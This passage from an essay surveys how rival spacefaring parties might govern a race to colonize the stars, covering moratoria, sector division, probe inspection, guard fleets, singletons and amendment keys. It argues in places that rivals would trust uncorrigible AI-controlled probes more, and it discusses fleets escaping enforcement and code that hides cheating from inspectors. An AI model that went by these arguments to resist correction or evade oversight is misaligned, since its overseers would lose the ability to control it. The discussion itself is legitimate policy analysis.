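P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no defensive advantage | neither of the others).

Assadi does not assign numbers to the three probabilities, but someone who puts each at 50% should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. If the three are equal, each would have to be under about 22% to bring that minimum below 1%. Assadi argues that dismissing the danger requires a set of rather confident beliefs.

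The formula might overstate the danger for probes on long, direct flights, since a lineage with only two generations has little chance to evolve. But competition before launch could still divide the universe in a way that nobody wanted.

An advantage for defenders lets colonists ignore rivals at oases they already hold, but it does not reserve empty ones for them. Either of the other two conditions, a government or an agreement, could restrain the race for empty oases, but only if it existed before the racers were out of reach.

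A single government might form by agreement or conquest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%, leaving it no strong rivals to race. But he points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the future.

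That shorter rule could be enough if probes copy themselves exactly. A government that controlled the first launches could write the same rules into every fleet, and the fleets would keep them even after the government fell. Anyone who launched later without those rules would find the nearby oases occupied, and defended if the first colonists had left caretakers. The rules would not bind aliens, though. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the coordination problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

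A government might prefer to allow no independent colonies. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson imagines that within a few centuries a strong world government will manage capitalist competition, overpopulation and the drift of values. It might notice that unrestrained interstellar colonization threatens all these policies, because independent colonies could change them locally. He also expects natural selection to speed up greatly once artificial life dominates, which would give the government more to manage.

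A ban on leaving would have to stop every attempt. If there is a 1% chance each century that somebody escapes, the ban has about even odds of lasting 6,900 years. By then growth at home may have ended, and a fleet sent in pursuit would be no faster than the one that escaped. A long ban could therefore outlast the period of growth and leave home unable to respond when the ban failed.

Ćirković's strongest objection to Torres also applies to such a ban. He argues that if diversity is dangerous enough to justify keeping people out of space, it is dangerous enough to justify suppressing it on Earth, and he blames the worst atrocities in history on attempts to impose uniformity. Crawford offers a milder alternative in *Brightening the Skies*. He thinks federal government, first of the planet and later among planets, could reduce the risks of expansion. Messages within the Solar System would take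 hours at most, so a federation there could negotiate common rules while its members were still within reach.

Sandberg warns that missing or bad ground rules could cause major waste once colonies lose contact. Good rules may be hard to find in time. In the interview, Assadi says that to choose the future, people would have to know what their actions will mean millions of years later, which is impossible now and may always be. The parties would therefore probably launch with some mistaken rules. They could correct these later if all the fleets accepted amendments, but a fleet that had escaped its rivals' reach might refuse any amendment that slowed it down.

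## What rivals could agree on and enforce

Rivals could try to build on an existing treaty, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids nations to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by use, occupation or any other means. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and supervise them. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of notes for lawyers, lists these rules and adds that the major spacefaring states never ratified the more ambitious Moon Agreement of 1979.

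These articles would do little to restrain a race to the stars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023), current agreements leave open whether private operators can claim territory for their own use or own what they extract. Registration covers spacecraft in orbit but not surface equipment such as mining machinery, which makes up most of a landed seed. The treaty requires states to provide "continuing supervision", which would be difficult with a probe that takes 200 years to answer. A lawyer might argue that only a probe that reports home and obeys orders could meet this requirement, but no court has considered the question. A state can also leave the treaty a year after giving notice, so it could give notice while still building its fleet.

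The Federation of American Scientists warns that amending the treaty may be too slow even for disputes over lunar resources. An article in The Space Review notes that China and Russia have declined to sign the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles promoted by the United States, and are planning a lunar base under their own framework. The article recommends developing the law without them. That may work for mining the Moon, but an agreement that leaves out the main rivals can't stop a race between them.

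In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research nonprofit Forethought, listed space governance among the problems that rapid progress in AI could make urgent. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, calls for a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern a galaxy. 80,000 Hours, in *Space governance*, doubts that long delays are feasible, because they may need more international agreement than anyone can get, and suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property and restrict weapons.

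### A moratorium on launches

Stone's case for a ban applies even without a race, because some disasters, such as vacuum decay, might destroy a whole galaxy, and each independent colony adds to the chance that somebody causes one. Stone used "probably" in the title to mean a chance of just over 50%. One commenter replied that most of the listed disasters either can be defended against or depend on doubtful physics.

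Stone would lift the ban once there was a system of government that

- spreads with the settlers or ahead of them,
- cannot be overthrown or evaded,
- knows every route to a galactic disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale,
- can observe any activity that might lead to one,
- has the power to prevent it, and
- can absorb or cooperate with any aliens it meets.

Stone admits that the middle requirements more or less describe God. A ban that lasted until all six were met might never end. A moratorium meant only to prevent a race could end much sooner, once the parties had agreed on rules for empty stars and a way to enforce them.

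If all the rivals waited a century to launch, they would lose very little, because cosmic expansion would carry only about one in 55 million reachable galaxies out of reach.

The parties could verify a moratorium by watching for launches, but this works better for heavy probes than for light ones. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes at least as much energy as humanity now uses in eight days. Sandberg also considers a 30-gram payload, which a one-gigawatt power station could bring to the same speed in five days with perfect equipment. If the probe carried a fusion rocket for braking, the launch would take about 16 months of the station's output, which might still escape notice in a much richer economy.

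The number of parties able to launch matters as much as the quality of monitoring. If each party has a 1% chance per century of successfully launching a probe, a moratorium among 100 parties has a 50% chance of failing within 69 years.

Penalties could reduce the temptation to cheat. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance, which they would lose if they broke it. In the race game of the previous section, a party gains 30 units by racing while its rival holds back. If the others detect a violation with probability q, the deposit must exceed 30/q. At even odds of detection, that is 60 units, more than the 50 an honest party expects from the whole agreement. A crew or an AI that leaves for good may also not care about losing the deposit.

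### Fugitives who outrun the law

*Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) examines what the law can do about a fleet that has already left. It assumes that future humans can keep expanding their industry to use any new resources, and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. On these assumptions, escape and expansion are both fairly easy for any spacefaring group of reasonable size. A group that others want to constrain will most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand in every direction to claim as many resources as it can.

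Fleeing works because the police can't go much faster than fugitives who are already close to the speed of light. If the police leave one year after the fugitives, police at 0.9c catch fugitives at 0.5c after about 1.1 light-years, police at 0.99c catch fugitives at 0.9c after 9.9 light-years, and police at 0.999c catch fugitives at 0.99c after 110 light-years. The police also have to find a craft that may have changed course after it left.

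Armstrong and colleagues note that a mass expansion could also prevent escape, because the fugitives would find somebody waiting wherever they went. They conclude that the shape of society in space may depend on which groups expand first. But a government that settles every nearby star in the name of law enforcement looks to its rivals just like a competitor trying to win the race. A related danger, raised in the online discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, is that the first party to industrialize space might shut everyone else out of it. Rivals who feared this would want a share in any force that went ahead.

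### Dividing the stars in advance

Ten parties could divide the sky into ten equal sectors and draw lots for them. Assadi gives the example of Alanya, Turkey, where fishers divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots, and moved along by one spot each day. They needed no outside police. A galactic version would lack the daily rotation, so a party that drew a poor sector would be stuck with it. If the parties were states, the division would probably also conflict with Article II, so they would need a new treaty.

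If everyone expands at full speed, an agreement to divide space into sectors largely enforces itself. The owner of a sector reaches its oases as soon as a trespasser could, and every seed a trespasser sends across the border is one fewer for its own sector. The agreement prevents border wars and the waste of several parties sending probes to the same star, but it doesn't reduce the resources each party burns to stay fast.

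Dividing the stars could also let the parties slow down, because nobody would lose a reserved star by arriving late. A fleet could stop for centuries to send a question home and wait for the answer without giving up its frontier. But this only works if everyone respects the borders. The table shows what happens in the flat galaxy of the earlier sections if nine of the ten parties slow down and one does not.

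| Slowdown accepted by the nine | Share of the frontier that the defector holds at 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|
| 0.23% (asking a parent colony) | 31% |
| 1% (ten years' halt in every thousand) | 54% |
| 2.4% (sparing a tenth of the fast-growing material) | 79% |
| 11% (asking an authority 27 light-years back) | All of it beyond about 1,400 light-years |

Several defectors do much more damage when they are spread among honest parties than when they are next to each other. If every second party defects, the honest parties lose their frontier about 54 light-years from home, even if they are only 1% slower than the defectors.

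### Inspecting what a probe will do

Before launch, the parties could inspect one another's probes to make sure they will respect the borders. Since all the seeds in a fleet should carry the same program, inspectors could study it once and then compare each seed's copy with it bit by bit.

Making sure that the program does what it seems to do is harder. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to cheat on an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. They wrote code for a detector meant to confirm that an object was a real warhead. The winning program looked harmless to expert readers but altered how much of the measurement it analyzed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass. Assadi adds that a programming language that allows formal proofs might have stopped this trick, but people could still misread what had been proved.

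Probes controlled by AI would be harder still to inspect. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate easily by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because an AI built like today's machine learning models may understand its own inner workings no better than we understand our brains.

Inspectors would also have to examine the hardware, since a hidden second computer could ignore the approved program. Taking a seed apart is slow, so they might want to check only a sample. If a cheat altered 100 seeds in a fleet of a million, inspectors would have to take apart about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered seed. If they missed them all, about five of the altered seeds would survive a 6-light-year flight in the worked example. Each survivor could found its own lineage, so a little cheating could matter more here than in nuclear disarmament, where a few hidden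 warheads may not upset the balance.

A builder may also refuse inspection to protect its engine designs. Assadi suggests that cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so a builder might one day prove that a probe obeys the treaty without revealing how its engine works. Nobody has done this for a system as complicated as a probe, and such a proof would not reveal a fleet that its builder never declared.

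### A treaty that every probe carries

The parties can inspect each other's probes only until launch, but they could agree on code that every probe in every fleet must carry and copy into its offspring. The code would make each probe stay in its own sector and act against any neighbor that left its own. Assadi mentions a similar idea from Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, "treaty bots" that rivals build together to enforce their agreements.

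The arrangement could tolerate some violators, because loyal colonies would police the frontier themselves. In the worked example, a violator lands 6 light-years from the nearest loyal colonies. News of the landing takes 6 years to reach them and their seeds take another 12 years to arrive, so the earliest reprisal comes in year 18, nine years before the violator is due to launch its own offspring. By then the violator's colony is worth about six seeds. Since only one seed in 20 survives the flight, the loyal colonies have to launch about 117 to match it, which is everything that six colonies have when they are ready to leave.

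The loyal side therefore needs about six nearby colonies for every violator, and can tolerate about one violator in every seven colonies. This estimate is optimistic, because all six must have seeds ready when they learn of the violation, and must then use them for the reprisal instead of for their own next generation. At the leading edge, where colonies average one surviving offspring each, the loyal lineages could lose their place at the front after a few such reprisals.

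Aviel Parrack used to think that strong defenses made a government of space unnecessary, because good colonies could protect themselves. In a comment on Stone's essay, Parrack now points out a drawback. If a colony tortured its inhabitants, its defenses could keep everyone else out even if they all agreed to intervene.

### Guards that leave first

Enforcement would be easier if enforcers were already at a star when a violator arrived. Sending them ahead would take relatively little mass. In the ideal case, launching a probe to every star in the galaxy at a Lorentz factor of 10 would take about one seven-thousandth of the Moon's mass.

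Guards at that speed fall behind light by about 0.005 years per light-year. If they leave h years before anyone else, even a violator traveling at almost the speed of light cannot overtake them within

h/0.005 = 200h light-years.

A ten-year head start therefore secures the stars within about 2,000 light-years, and a 500-year head start secures the whole galaxy. In the worked example, adding 27 years would give each guard time to build up the strength of 20 seeds before a violator could land. A moratorium of five to six centuries would then be long enough, and is much more plausible than a permanent ban.

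Guards could instead travel with the settlers. Parrack imagines powerful escorts that help each group build its first factories at its new star and check that what it builds meets the rules. Such an escort can restrain only the fleet it travels with. If it takes a tenth of each colony's resources, it slows the fleet by 2.4%, and unescorted rivals pull ahead.

Guards that leave first can deal with almost any number of late violators, but a flaw in their shared program would appear at every star. The parties could reduce this risk by sending three guards to each star, each built independently by a different party, so that two could overrule or overpower a faulty third. The launch would then use about 1/2,300 of the Moon's mass. This safeguard would still fail if two of the builders conspired.

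| Instrument | What it prevents | How parties verify it | Who can break it | After contact is lost | Defectors it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch moratorium | Any race, while it lasts | Watching for launches | Anyone who can launch in secret | Has no hold on a fleet that escaped | None, unless faster ships can still catch them |
| Advance division | Contests over the same star | Watching the borders | Any fleet faster than its neighbors | Holds where owners arrive first | Many if all expand at full speed, otherwise none for long |
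| Inspection before launch | Known fleets with hidden aims | Reading programs and taking seeds apart | A clever cheat, or a builder who hides a fleet | Lasts as long as probes copy themselves exactly | None that gets past the inspectors |
| Treaty inside every probe | Trespass by the parties' own fleets | Inspection, then checks between neighbors | Non-signers, and lineages that redesign themselves | Keeps working locally | About one colony in seven, at best |
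| Guards sent first | Settlement by anyone who breaks the rules | Joint construction | Whoever controls or corrupts the guards | Keeps working locally | Any number of weak latecomers, but only one bad builder in three |

The instruments work better together. A moratorium gives inspectors time to work and guards time to get ahead. A division gives the guards a simple rule to enforce. None of them helps much if a capable party stays out and launches before the guards do.

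### A single decision-maker

Guards at every star under one set of rules would come close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. In 2004 he argued that unguided evolution might slowly eliminate everything people care about, even while still producing complex and intelligent beings. In one of his later examples, which Assadi retells, digital minds lose consciousness because consciousness does not help them compete. Bostrom concluded that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits bring success.

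In 2006 Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A democratic world government, a dictator or an AI could fill this role. So could a strong set of shared norms, if it included effective means of enforcement. By this definition, rivals could create a singleton by treaty and remain separate in everything else.

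A singleton could change what selection among probes favors without having to stop it. For example, the guards could turn away any seed from a colony that had launched too early. The fastest lineages would then leave no descendants, and those that kept the rules would fill the galaxy. Selection would also favor lineages that found loopholes, so somebody would have to keep closing the loopholes.

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, and he would not count a government of Earth as one if independent colonies in space could challenge it.

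Joe Carlsmith is wary of remedies like this, although he suspects that the best futures require considerable control over locusts and their like. He compares preventing future competitors to Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. He warns that people who call for central control tend to picture the version they would like best, but may get tyranny, incompetence or a culture that never changes again. He also doubts that anyone could control competition completely, since it arises inside organizations and minds as well as between them.

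A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every kind of value except locust values. Carlsmith answered that other values might also have an unfair advantage, but agreed that the problem shrinks if only a narrow range has to be excluded. Stone concedes that the proposed government has "very authoritarian vibes", but hopes that a long period of reflection would show how to keep it compatible with freedom.

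Parrack would separate power from privilege. The enforcers would be strong, but builders would limit what they could do and make their reasoning open to checking, while everyone else would live with few restrictions. Parrack admits to skipping over many difficulties in this sketch. In a later post, Stone passes on Jacob Watts's suggestion of monitors with little power, which would delete everything irrelevant they see and raise an alarm rather than intervene.

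These replies work better for a race than for Stone's galactic disasters. To prevent anyone from triggering vacuum decay, a government might have to watch everything done by anyone with enough energy to trigger it. A guard enforcing a division of the stars needs to know only who has landed and whether the star belongs to them, and can then leave the owners alone. But the guard must be strong enough to destroy a new colony, and whoever captured the guards would hold that power at every star, however narrow the rules were.

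### When a promise has to outlast its makers

Corrigibility creates a problem for every instrument that relies on the probes themselves. A fully corrigible probe may break the treaty as soon as its builders tell it to. Even if inspectors find that it intends to stay in its sector, a new order could change that a century later. Rivals would find it easier to trust an uncorrigible probe that passed the same inspection.

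The builders could solve this by building the treaty permanently into the probe, but then nobody could correct the treaty. If the parties agreed to spare any planet with life but defined life too narrowly, their probes would destroy the same unrecognized kind of life at star after star, and would reject any order to spare it that conflicted with the fixed definition.

If the treaty can be amended, its amendments have to bind every fleet, including those that vote against them. Under the Outer Space Treaty, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. That rule would be nearly useless for probes, because a fleet that accepted an amendment slowing its expansion would lose its frontier to fleets that declined.

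The parties could share this power by each holding a key and requiring a minimum number of signatures. The table assumes ten parties, each with an independent 10% chance of being controlled by the same hostile group.

| Signatures required | Chance that the group can force an amendment | Chance that it can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | Almost none |
| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.0009% | 1.3% |
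| 10 of 10 | Almost none | 65% |

Requiring six or seven of the ten signatures gives good protection against both dangers. This assumes that the parties are independent, but a single powerful state or a flaw in software they all used could compromise many keys at once. Over thousands of years, most of the parties will probably disappear, and their successors may dispute who owns the keys.

Amendments reach distant probes later than near ones. If each probe obeyed a new rule on receipt, neighbors might follow different rules, and those still following the old one could gain territory. The parties can avoid this by giving each amendment a start date late enough for it to reach the whole front first.

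### Fixed rules with correctable goals

A layered design could combine the two approaches. The parties would fix a few rules permanently, let a supermajority amend others, and leave each fleet's goals to its own builders.

The fixed layer might contain four rules:

1. Settle only in your own sector.
2. Launch only seeds that carry an exact copy of this layer.
3. Keep a working receiver, and obey amendments that carry enough valid signatures.
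4. Always obey a genuine order from your own builders to stop.

The amendable layer would hold definitions and numbers, such as what counts as life or how long a colony must stay before it launches. Parrack similarly proposes permanent bans on "catastrophe" and "tyranny", with definitions that can change as cultures do. A majority could abuse the power to amend, for instance by redrawing sector boundaries, so shrinking a party's sector should require that party's signature.

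In the last layer, each fleet's builders could freely change what their probes build, whom they serve and what they value. The only orders they could not give would be orders to break the treaty. Rivals mostly fear orders to trespass, while builders who discover a mistake mostly want to stop their probes or give them better goals, so the fixed rules take away relatively little of what makes corrigibility useful. The rules also make corrigibility less of a disadvantage in the race, because a fleet that stops to wait for an answer keeps its sector.

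The parties could use the amendable layer to require every colony to wait at least 40 years before launching probes, which would give it time to consult an authority up to 20 light-years away. This would lower the common wave speed from 0.153c to 0.147c, about 4%. If one party in ten ignored the rule and nobody stopped them, the defectors would take the whole frontier after about 87,000 light-years of expansion. If defectors held half the parties' territory in a single block, the half that complied would last for only about 1,200 light-years of expansion.

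Several weaknesses remain. A builder could give its probes a goal that was legal but hostile, such as building up weapons inside its own sector. Translating the fixed layer for a new kind of computer could also introduce mistakes. The parties could require enough signatures for each translation, but colonies would then have to wait for approval of any major redesign, and a fleet that skipped this step would be faster.

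The four fixed rules could also turn out to be mistaken. The parties could allow amendments signed by all ten of them, but one captured or vanished party would be enough to prevent any change. Or they could let the rules expire after, say, a million years. In the worked example a fleet crosses the galaxy in about 650,000 years, so by the expiry date hardly any empty stars would remain to race for, and the first settlers would have had time to build their defenses. An expiry date would limit how long a mistake could last, but every party would know the date and could prepare to attack as soon as it passed.
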